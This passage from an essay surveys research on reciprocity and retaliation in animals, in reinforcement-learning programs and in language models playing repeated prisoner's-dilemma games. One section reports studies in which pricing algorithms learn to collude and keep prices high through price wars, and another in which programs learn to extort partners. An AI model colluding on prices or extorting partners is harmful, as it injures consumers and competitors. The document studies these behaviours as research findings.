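Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson tested these explanations in a 2013 study. Over two years, they removed 20 captive bats from their group one at a time, withheld food and then returned them. The amount of food a bat had received from another best predicted how much it gave that bat, and mattered 8.5 times as much as kinship. Most pairs that shared food were unrelated. Donors also started the sharing more often than recipients did, which is hard to explain by pestering.

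Two bats that often roost together and groom each other would exchange a lot of food even if neither kept track of it, so a correlation between giving and receiving does not prove that bats withhold food from those that have failed to help. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, describe sharing that develops through preferred company and grooming. A donor may also respond directly to hunger. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats give more help to partners that smell hungry, and suggests that vampire bats, which sniff and groom each other before sharing, may use odour in the same way.

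If bats fed any hungry companion they were attached to, they would often be fed in return, because every bat sometimes fails to find food. If their attachment also weakened when a companion stopped helping, they would be reciprocating without keeping track of individual meals. To test this, researchers would have to prevent one bat from giving food and see whether its partner then gives it less.

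In other species, animals that seem to reciprocate may simply be acting in their own interest. Small birds often mob predators, gathering to harass them. *Game theory in biology* mentions field experiments in which neighbouring pied flycatchers seemed to reciprocate help with mobbing. But a bird that joins a large mob faces less risk and benefits if the predator leaves, and birds of other species often join in. The review also cites the conclusion that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare, and that mutual benefit and coercion matter more.

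Chimpanzees are a clearer case. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes an experiment that resembles the trust game. One chimpanzee could take a guaranteed reward that left her partner with nothing, or defer to the partner, who could then take food only for herself or provide it for both. Partners were more likely to provide food for both after the first chimpanzee had appeared to risk her own reward for them. In follow-up experiments, chimpanzees did not reward animals they had only seen help others. They seem to have been forming friendships rather than rewarding good behaviour in general.

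### Chimpanzees, theft and unequal offers

Chimpanzees also retaliate against the individual that harmed them. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) let a chimpanzee pull a rope that collapsed a table holding another chimpanzee's food. Pulling the rope gained it no food. Chimpanzees collapsed the table more often when the other had stolen the food from them than when a human had taken it and given it to the other. They had lost the food in both cases and could see another chimpanzee eating it, so disappointment alone doesn't explain the difference. Anger at the thief would explain it, and a chimpanzee can be angry without planning to deter later thefts.

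According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, researchers have been unable to get chimpanzees to collapse a thief's tray when the victim was another animal. Chimpanzees have reportedly stepped into other animals' fights as apparently impartial peacekeepers, but stopping a fight is different from punishing whoever started it.

In 2007, Jensen and his colleagues also tested whether chimpanzees would refuse an unfair share. They used a version of the ultimatum game in which one chimpanzee chose between two fixed ways of dividing ten raisins. The other could accept by pulling the tray within reach, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Responders nearly always accepted two raisins out of ten, even when the proposer could have offered five. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this implies an α of at most 1/3, which is lower than most people's and could be zero.

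Darby Proctor and colleagues reported a seemingly contrary result in 2013. Proposers chose between a token for an equal division of food and a token for a division that favoured the proposer. They tended to choose the equal token when the partner had to help exchange it, and the selfish one when the partner had no say. The researchers inferred that chimpanzees and people have similar preferences about division.

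But no responder in Proctor's experiment refused an unequal offer, so the proposers had no refusals to learn from. The two studies are compatible if chimpanzees sometimes offer more to a partner whose help they need but will accept whatever they get. Only the responder has to give up food to reject an unfair division, so the responder's choice is the better test of a fairness standard. Chimpanzees do not show one on that test, though they do punish theft.

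### Cucumbers and grapes

The best-known evidence for fairness in animals comes from capuchin monkeys. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) trained pairs of them to exchange a token for a piece of cucumber. When one monkey received a grape instead, the other often stopped exchanging tokens or refused the cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal interpreted this as inequity aversion, a dislike of receiving less than someone else.

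Refusing the cucumber made the outcome less equal. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game reduces inequality, whereas refusing a reward in most animal experiments increases it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, if the cucumber is worth c and the grape g, a monkey that accepts gets c − α(g − c) and one that refuses gets −αg, where α is how strongly it dislikes being behind. Accepting is better by c(1 + α), which is positive for every α, so a monkey that followed the formula would always eat the cucumber. The refusal could still be a protest at how the human had treated the monkey, or it could have nothing to do with the other monkey.

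A monkey may refuse cucumber just because it has seen a grape. To separate this from a dislike of inequality, researchers can show the monkey a better food without giving it to a partner, for example by putting it in an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species.

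The first analysis tested whether animals refused more often when a partner was treated better. The estimated odds of refusal were about 29% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second tested whether they refused more often when a better food was on display, whoever received it. The odds were about 67% higher, a significant difference. The third compared trials in which a partner got the better food with trials in which the animals only saw it, and found no difference in the odds of refusal.

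The third result is the strongest evidence against inequity aversion, but its 95% interval runs from odds about a third lower to odds about 41% higher, so a modest effect is still possible. The result for capuchins is particularly uncertain because this comparison included only three capuchin studies, with 30 monkeys. Ritov and colleagues also lacked data from seven eligible studies, although only one of these had reported inequity aversion. They left out research on dogs, which mostly measures how long an animal keeps obeying commands and has often found an effect.

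Monkeys may therefore object to inequality in situations these experiments don't reproduce. But their refusals are no longer good evidence that human fairness began with a dislike of inequality shared by other animals. The refusals also show how easily an observer can mistake an agent's disappointment for a standard of fairness.

### Memory and patience

In a 2004 paper, Jeffrey Stevens and Marc Hauser argued that reciprocity is rare in animals because it demands too much of them. An animal has to recognise its partners, remember what each one did, compare the value of favours, notice cheating and wait for the return. Many animals are very bad at waiting. In later experiments by Stevens and colleagues, cotton-top tamarins would wait only about eight seconds for six pieces of food when they could have two immediately.

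If the value of food to a tamarin falls by a constant proportion each second, it drops by two thirds in eight seconds and by half in about five. With the payoffs used earlier, permanent retaliation deters defection only if δ is at least 1/2, so the next round would have to follow within about five seconds. An experiment with blue jays supports the idea that impatience hinders cooperation. David Stephens and colleagues (2002) found that jays kept cooperating with a partner that played tit for tat if they had to let their food accumulate over several rounds before eating, but cooperation broke down when they could eat after every round.

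Patience in this sense matters only to an animal that compares rewards and decides what to do, so it doesn't matter to a soybean. If natural selection has built the rule into an organism, δ depends mainly on the chance that the partners will interact again, and an impatient animal may still follow a rule that benefits it over its lifetime.

The other demands can shrink too. A nodule stays where it is, so the plant doesn't need to recognise the bacteria in it or remember their past output. A rat that can smell hunger doesn't need to estimate how much a partner would value a meal. All the demands apply to an animal that meets many partners in different places and exchanges different kinds of favour with long delays, as people do. Reciprocity should therefore be more common where the partners' circumstances reduce these demands.

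### What evolution might produce elsewhere

If species as different as soybeans and chimpanzees respond to what their partners do, perhaps life on other planets would too. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (2017) argue that intelligent organisms anywhere have probably faced similar physical and social problems, and that natural selection would have given them some similar solutions. They expect traces of these solutions to survive in more abstract kinds of thinking. Their main examples are searching for resources, feeling aversion and sending signals, so applying the argument to retaliation means extending it.

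Game theory gives the step some support, since the threshold for δ is the same on any planet. But Axelrod and Hamilton's argument requires the same organisms to meet repeatedly. Creatures that drift through an ocean and rarely meet twice would gain little by retaliating against a defection, however intelligent they were.

Partners in reciprocity also have to be separate individuals with different interests. Suppose that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success by c and increases the recipient's by b. Natural selection favours helping between genetically identical members of a clone whenever b is greater than c, even if the recipient never helps in return. An intelligent species that lived in such clones could cooperate closely without needing retaliation, and might have no strategy for dealing with strangers.

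Mobile creatures with many partners would also need to tell them apart and keep track of how each had behaved. They could do this through a memory of events, an attachment that grows and fades, or a chemical mark left on the partner's body. Any of these could support reciprocity, but each would lead to different mistakes and different ways of making peace. The folk theorem allows many agreements, so the shared pressure to reciprocate would not determine what these creatures considered a breach.

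Even if extraterrestrials had evolved rules much like ours, they would have evolved them for dealing with each other. A message to a planet 100 light years away takes 100 years to arrive and a reply takes another 100, so each round of a repeated game between the two sides would last two centuries. A habit of reciprocity that evolved among neighbours might have no effect at that distance.

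## Artificial learners that arrive at retaliation through reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries different moves, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to make the moves that earned more reward more likely. Nobody has to program in what retaliation is or what it achieves. Unlike with bats, researchers can also copy the program, stop it from learning, and give it a new partner.

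### Why two learners usually end up defecting

Nearly all the prisoner's dilemma experiments in this section use the same game, with the payoffs scaled differently. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, that player gets −1 and the defector gets 2. With these payoffs, both grim trigger and tit for tat deter defection when δ is at least 1/2.

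In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of programs on this game with δ at 0.96. Each program consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round, so it could have become tit for tat, the grim trigger or an extorter. But ordinary learners almost always ended up defecting whatever their partner had done, and averaged 0.02 points a round.

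At each step, a "naive" learner works out how its reward would change if it altered its own probabilities of cooperating and its partner's stayed the same. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show when this leads the learner to cooperate more. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after a cooperation and q after a defection, and let r = p − q. Cooperating once more lowers the learner's reward by 1 and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by r, which is worth 2r to the learner. Cooperating more increases its reward only if r is above 1/2 or, more generally, above the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

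A partner that cooperates 70% of the time after a cooperation and 40% of the time after a defection has an r of 0.3. The learner gets back only 0.6 for each point it gives up to help this partner, so it learns to cooperate less. If p and q are random, r exceeds 1/2 one time in eight, so most partners reward defection early in training. Once both players always defect, r is zero and neither gains by changing.

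A learner could escape by raising its own r, which would give its partner a reason to cooperate. But this helps only after the partner has learned to cooperate more, and the naive calculation treats the partner as fixed.

Some simple learners do cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs that used win-stay, lose-shift to cooperate at a high rate when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Helping was also less of a sacrifice in this game, since the helper gave up only a sixth of what the other player gained, compared with half in the experiments above.

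### Building in the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the calculation so that it includes the partner's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two programs' probabilities and V₁ the first program's expected reward. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Their method, called LOLA after the paper's title, adjusts it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next. That step depends on θ₁, because the first program's behaviour affects which changes would raise its partner's reward. If the first program answers defection with defection, the partner earns less by defecting and its next step is towards cooperation. The calculation counts this as a gain from retaliating.

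Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit for tat with a probability of 81.0% and averaged 0.94 points a round, compared with 20.8% and 0.02 points for naive pairs. The 20.8% probably arises because a program that always defects does what tit for tat would do after a defection. It can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs were cooperating, since their average would then have been about 0.2.

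The next table gives the average payoff to the program in each row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA learner | 0.72 | 0.96 |

A program does better using LOLA, whichever kind of learner it meets. A naive learner also gains from meeting a LOLA learner, although it gets the smaller share.

The method requires the partner's probabilities. In a more complex game, programs moved around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the partner's colour reduced the partner's score. LOLA learners with access to each other's internal settings took their own colour about 80% of the time, but this fell to about 60% when they estimated those settings from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each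 program tries to shape the other's learning without allowing for the other doing the same.

LOLA's designers supplied the fact that a partner learns from how others treat it. This is close to the last inference that Yudkowsky's punched AI had to make, that hitting back changes what others do later. The results show that tit for tat can follow from this fact, but not that a program would discover the fact for itself.

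### Retaliation from a mixture of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got programs to cooperate without building in any assumption about how partners learn. Each program was a small neural network that played 100-round games and took all the earlier rounds of the current game as input. Training changed the network only between games, but the network could still adapt during a game by responding to those earlier rounds.

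The programs played half of their games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities. They received no label identifying the kind of partner. Weis and colleagues trained them in two ways. One was a standard method that adjusts the network directly according to reward. In the other, the network learned to predict moves and rewards, simulated the next 15 rounds, and became more likely to choose the moves that looked better in the simulation. Both methods led to cooperation between learners across ten random starting points.

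To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the training into stages. They first trained a program only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify how its partner played and settle on the best response within a single game.

They then froze this program and trained a new one against it. The frozen program could no longer learn between games, but it still adapted during them, and would cooperate more when this raised its reward. The new program learned to extort it. Extorters averaged about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the standard one, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. The standard method may not have produced ordinary extortion, since Weis and colleagues thought the irregular play suggested a more complex way of exploiting that particular network.

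Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative. To see how this can happen, suppose an extorter returns 80% of cooperations and never forgives a defection. Each time its partner cooperates, the partner gives up 1 and gets back 1.6 on average, a gain of 0.6. The extorter receives 2 and gives up 0.8, a gain of 1.2. The partner gains half as much as the extorter but still benefits from cooperating, because the extorter's r of 0.8 is above 1/2. When two such extorters meet, both have an r of 0.8, so each gains by cooperating more. They would end up in mutual defection if they could not adapt, like Press and Dyson's extorters, but when they can, the first change that benefits them is to forgive some defections.

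The networks' strategies were more complicated than this. The last stage was also less reliable with the standard method, where extorters at first moved towards cooperation but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

The full training combines these pressures. Each program meets so many different fixed strategies that it has to keep adapting during games, and this leaves the learners open to extortion by one another.

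Two further experiments by Weis and colleagues, each removing part of the arrangement, support this explanation. In one, they told each program what it was facing, either by giving it a fixed partner's probabilities or by marking the partner as another learner. In the other, they trained learners only against each other. In both experiments, the learners ended up defecting against each other. A program that already knows its partner's type has less need to adapt during the game, which leaves an extorter less to exploit. Unlike FairBot, which cooperates because it can read its partner's decision rule, a learner facing another learner was told only its partner's type.

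Removing the fixed strategies also changed the games used for the predictive method's initial training, so either change could have caused its collapse. The standard method had no such initial training, but it collapsed too. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which raises a more general doubt. Players who reasoned backwards from the last round would defect throughout. These small networks evidently did not learn to do so, but a more capable learner might.

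### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

Wolfe and Plotkin studied populations of naive learners, which don't anticipate anyone else's learning. In their main simulations, 2,500 agents begin with random values of p and q. At each step, every agent plays all the others and then changes its p and q in the direction that most increases its average payoff.

If all the agents learn at the same rate, they end up always defecting. If their rates vary widely around the same average, they learn to cooperate after nearly every cooperation and to forgive about half of defections. With these payoffs, the formula for generous tit for tat also gives one half as the highest safe rate of forgiveness.

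At first, most random partners in both populations have a low r, so agents become less willing to cooperate after either move and stop forgiving defection. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time. Slow learners have changed less by then, and because they now rarely meet cooperation, their response to it hardly affects their payoff. Those that began with a high p therefore mostly keep it.

Eventually all the agents have q close to zero and differ only in how often they return cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a theorem about this stage. If an opponent has reciprocity s, and helping costs c and gives b, the theorem assigns that opponent the weight

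(bs − c)(s + 1).

The weight is positive when s exceeds c/b, because cooperating with that opponent then has a net benefit. Let P be the average contribution of the positive weights across the population, and Q the size of the negative contribution. If P is greater than Q and agents continue not to forgive, the whole population reaches tit for tat in a finite number of steps. An agent that always defects gains the least from becoming more reciprocal, so if it gains, all the others do too. Each step then makes the population more reciprocal, which increases P further.

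The theorem also gives a condition for universal defection. Agents that already reciprocate gain more from meeting other reciprocators, so the condition multiplies each positive weight by the largest advantage any agent could get from it. If the total is still negative, every agent ends up always defecting.

Suppose some agents always defect and the rest reciprocate cooperation about 80% of the time. With b = 2 and c = 1, a reciprocator has a weight of 1.08 and a defector −1. The population moves to tit for tat if more than 48% are reciprocators, and to constant defection if fewer than about 3.6% are. Between those figures, the theorem doesn't determine the outcome.

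The condition for defection covers the full model, but the condition for tit for tat holds only if agents continue not to forgive, and forgiving becomes advantageous once others reciprocate enough. In the simulation with varied learning rates, agents began to forgive before P exceeded Q, so the theorem does not explain that population's success. The other population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, so the theorem does guarantee its failure. The evidence that varied rates lead to cooperation therefore comes from simulation.

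That evidence is fairly strong. Agents in the varied population still learned to cooperate when Wolfe and Plotkin gave them all the same low learning rate after forgiveness had collapsed. Agents in the uniform population still learned to defect when they were given varied rates at that stage. The outcome depends on how much reciprocity survives the collapse. In 500 further simulations for each population, the researchers disturbed some of the agents after cooperation was established. Reciprocity always returned in populations with varied rates and never in those with uniform rates.

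Even without variation in learning rates, small random changes to strategies led a population of learners to cooperate, although two such learners on their own still ended up defecting. Cooperation was less dependable in populations of ten agents, and no amount of variation produced it when helping gave too little benefit relative to what the helper gave up.

This model gives every agent separate responses to cooperation and defection, and about one in eight agents starts out reciprocating strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Learning preserves and spreads this existing reciprocity, without any agent reasoning about deterrence.

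### Price wars between programs

Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma. They earn more if both keep prices high, but either can gain customers by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price, the equilibrium of a single round.

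The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that a temporary punishment sustained the high prices. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, found price wars in a market where the programs had less information. Low prices set off these wars, whether they resulted from undercutting or from a fall in demand. The programs therefore sometimes punished a partner that had done nothing, as tit for tat can when information is unreliable.

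Later researchers have disputed that the price wars are punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports Epivent and Lambin's finding that programs start a price war after a price increase as well as after a cut. A seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival, so a program that starts a price war in both cases isn't responding only to harm.

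Such a rule could still deter harm. A lobster crew that raided its neighbours after both gifts and thefts would give them a reason to leave its traps alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed path. So they looked for other signs of such a rule in 1,024 pairs of programs, which they had trained together and then frozen.

They reproduced the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 92% of pairs the cut lowered the seller's total profit. But the return to high prices is weaker evidence of temporary punishment than it first appears. Each program bases its price only on each seller's last price. With 15 possible prices there are 225 combinations, and a frozen pair always moves from a given combination to the same next one. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same final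 price or cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random rules returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, though they took about 14 steps compared with five for trained pairs.

The trained programs also did badly against an opponent that punished price cuts. When each was paired with a grim-trigger program, which responded to a price cut by charging the competitive price for ever, 77% of them undercut it within four periods. Hand-written punishment rules fitted into the same table of responses, so the programs' format was not the obstacle.

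Prices also fell when programs were paired with partners they had not trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.669, while programs from different pairs averaged 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had found that rematched programs could partly restore high prices if they kept learning, but this took tens of thousands of periods.

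The strongest evidence against deterrence is a calculation of how a seller could best exploit a partner that has stopped learning. Cutting its price for one period usually lowered the seller's profit, but the best long-term plan raised it by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting before they found such plans. Training five pairs under conditions closer to the original ones reduced the gain to 10.4%. The price wars therefore deterred brief price cuts, but would not have deterred a seller that could plan ahead.

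Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defend their interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reaffirming that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) also treats the learned rules as an implicit code of punishments, but it bases this on the 2020 experiment, whose interpretation is disputed.

Other recent results depend on how the programs learn and change their prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more advanced learning method that can choose any price instead of one of 15. In 36% of simulations, punishments made one-period departures unprofitable. In the rest, the profitable departures typically gained only hundredths of a percent. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds signs of reward and punishment under some arrangements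 for updating prices but not under others. Learned punishment is therefore possible in these markets, but to establish it, researchers need to know whether a longer departure would be profitable, as well as whether a single forced cut starts a price war.

### Programs with a built-in dislike of inequality

Designers can also give a program an incentive to punish. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) added a version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula to the rewards of some of their programs. In one of their games, programs eat apples that grow only if one of them cleans a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. Lowering a program's reward when it is ahead of others leads it to share such work, while lowering its reward when it is behind gives it a reason to punish those that take more.

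*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses games in which a program can give up 1 point to take 50 from another. Suppose two programs follow Fehr and Schmidt's formula and one is at least 50 points behind. Punishing narrows the gap by 49 points, so it is worthwhile for the program that is behind if its α, which measures how much it dislikes being behind, is above 1/49, or about 0.02. That is a very slight dislike compared with the α above 1/2 that a person needed in the laboratory game where one token destroyed three.

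A self-interested program in the same game loses 1 by punishing and gains only if the other learns to behave differently, which is the same difficulty a naive learner faces in the prisoner's dilemma. Wei and colleagues made their programs give weight to the others' rewards and to equality. These programs earned more in total and divided the rewards more equally than self-interested programs, which could also punish.

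Programs usually need to see each other's rewards to compare them. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each program learn what its own rewards depended on and use this to estimate how well the others were doing. In all three games, the best of these programs did better than self-interested ones on total reward and on a measure based on the product of the programs' rewards. But the most productive arrangements often left one program with almost nothing, so concern for others did not guarantee an equal result.

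A program with a built-in penalty for inequality can be hard to distinguish from a self-interested one that learned to retaliate for reward. If researchers stop both from learning and put them where retaliation can no longer change an opponent's behaviour, both may go on retaliating. If training continued there, the self-interested program should stop, because retaliating would only lower its reward. The other program would still have a reason to punish when it was behind, because reducing its opponent's lead would reduce the penalty.

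### Whether retaliation is hard to invent

The trained programs show that an agent can learn to retaliate without the chain of inferences that makes retaliation look hard to invent in Yudkowsky's account of the punched AI. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents only change in the direction that raises their payoff. The standard method used by Weis and colleagues adjusts a network according to reward, without requiring it to predict its partner. Their other method does predict what will happen over the next 15 rounds, so its success is weaker evidence that a program can learn to retaliate without foresight.

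Two naive learners that meet only each other usually fail to learn retaliation, even when their possible strategies include tit for tat. Programs succeeded when researchers let them anticipate a partner's learning, trained them with varied partners, or preserved reciprocity in a population until it became advantageous. Natural selection can favor reciprocity wherever such conditions occur, without anyone arranging them.

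Reasoning helps when conditions change. A program that understood why retaliation deters could check whether a new partner responds to it and hold back when a partner was willing to cooperate. Most of the frozen pricing programs undercut such a partner within four periods and started a permanent price war.

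## Language models, which learned from human accounts of revenge and trust

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Unlike the reward-trained programs in the last section, which learned to retaliate without any words for it, a language model learns the words for retaliation before it plays its first game. Its training text includes revenge tragedies, court judgments, apologies and textbook chapters on the prisoner's dilemma.

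A language model's behaviour is unusually hard to interpret because the model learned from human accounts of revenge and trust. It might write that its partner betrayed it and that it will no longer cooperate, as a wronged person might. It could have learned to produce that sentence whether or not anything inside it resembles resentment. Similarly, Yudkowsky's AI that had read human archives could retrieve "punch back" without having learned what punching back achieves.

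### Telling imitation from understanding

A model trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments can play tit for tat from memory. Researchers can make recall less useful by giving the moves neutral names, or by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Against tit for tat at δ = 0.6, for example, alternating between defecting and cooperating earns the most with the usual payoffs, but always cooperating earns the most if the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4. A model that has only learned to cooperate with tit for tat would play both games the same way.

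Researchers can also change how likely the players are to meet again, and they can compare what a model writes with what it does next. Models do well on many of these tests, but no model has been consistent across all of them.

Passing these tests would show that a model understands consequences, but not what motivates it, since even a person who fully understands deterrence can want revenge.

### Grudges and forgiveness in early models

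*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models in repeated games against each other, simple human-like strategies and people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, where a player can succeed by looking after its own payoff. They did worse when two players had to settle on one of two options and each preferred a different one. Fairness standards solve this problem, but training on a great deal of text about fairness did not enable the models to solve it.

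The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) labeled the moves F and J to hide which one was defection. GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, was particularly unforgiving. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), once the other player defected, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even if that player went back to cooperating.

In repeated games run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. This would look like a grudge in a person, but a one-line program playing the grim trigger strategy does the same. GPT-4 played differently when the researchers told it more about its opponent, so its severity was at least partly a response to the prompt.

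By contrast, the survey describes 100-round games in which three other early models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially slow to retaliate against opponents who seldom defected. All these models had learned from large collections of human writing, so such training does not by itself determine how a model responds to a defection.

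### Shortening the future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments against ten hand-written strategies, including tit for tat and the grim trigger, and let the more successful players multiply between phases. They varied the expected length of matches by changing the probability that a match would end after each round. This probability was fixed within a match, and the prompt included it. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

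| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

By the thresholds worked out earlier, grim trigger and tit for tat can both sustain cooperation in the first two rows, but neither can in the third. Gemini's play followed this pattern. GPT-4o mini cooperated more as the expected number of rounds fell, and died out in the third tournament.

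The models also explained each move. In the shortest matches, nearly all of Gemini's sampled explanations mentioned the time horizon. In one match, GPT-4o mini's explanation mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, but the model cooperated on the grounds that this could build trust. The explanation uses the language of repeated games, but the 75% chance doesn't support its conclusion.

Gemini's result is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The prompt called the moves C and D and gave the standard payoffs, so the model could have recalled the textbook advice to defect when there are no future rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. In another tournament, they kept reintroducing a program that moved at random, and Gemini's rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from 3% to 11%. They interpret this as adaptation to noise, but forgiving the random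 program could only lose points, because its next move doesn't depend on how other players treat it.

Later findings conflict on whether the prospect of meeting again affects how models behave. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, with or without written reasoning. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* found that models behaved the same way in one-off meetings as with fixed neighbours they would meet again. The models also responded less than people do to what others did, and often fell into a two-round cycle that they generated themselves.

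### The same game across developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length. Neutral letters stood for the moves and changed from trial to trial. In the cooperation games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

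| | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate if its partner had cooperated in the previous round than if its partner had defected. For GPT-5 Nano the difference was about one point, so its partners had no reason to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, which rewarded defection.

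Claude often cooperated in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for itself, or may not have reasoned backwards from the end. A simpler explanation is that Claude was reciprocating. A tit-for-tat program values nothing, yet it also cooperates in round ten with any opponent that cooperated in round nine. Claude's opponents were fixed programs, some of which always defect, so even a perfect reciprocator would have cooperated in only some of the final rounds.

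Gemini 3 Pro's play in the last round is better evidence of strategic grasp. It cooperated in over half of its moves through round nine and in none in round ten, so its play depended on whether the other player could still respond. Using neutral letters doesn't rule out recall, because the payoffs were still the standard prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-5 Nano's explanations referred to the "dominant strategy", a term the model supplied itself. Affonso planned versions with cover stories but did not run them at scale.

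Models from the same developer could differ as much as models from rival developers. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over four generations. Affonso attributes such differences to how each company trains its models after they have learned from text, but his comparison can't identify the cause. The estimates for the nine largest models are rough because each played only one trial of each game against each opponent.

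OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. These percentages are a poor guide to how those models play, because cooperation changed so much between generations.

### When longer memory reduces cooperation

A reciprocator needs to remember at least the last round. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can see many more. They paired copies of seven freely downloadable models, most small by current standards, and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Another round followed with probability 0.99, so the future mattered far more than any of the thresholds requires.

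Across four games, letting models see more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The prisoner's dilemma was mostly an exception, since five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see at least one past round. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In a trust game, Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 51% to under 10%.

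To test whether this came from accumulated grievances, Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning. As the history grew, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent, while words about trust and sustained cooperation became rarer. The models seem to have stopped planning for joint gains more than they became angrier, though word counts are a crude measure of both.

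The researchers also kept the history shown in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the history's content mattered, not just its length. One explanation is that a model tends to continue whatever pattern fills its prompt. Another is that it treats the history as evidence about its partner, as the lender in the earlier trust game did. Both explanations predict more cooperation after the invented history, so the experiment can't separate them.

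Models often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before moving. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it gave only its move and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another defection easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to nearly 100% in three games, including two that the examples didn't cover. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. It also played only against copies of itself, so it is unclear whether it would still retaliate against an opponent that kept defecting.

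### Apologies and the next move

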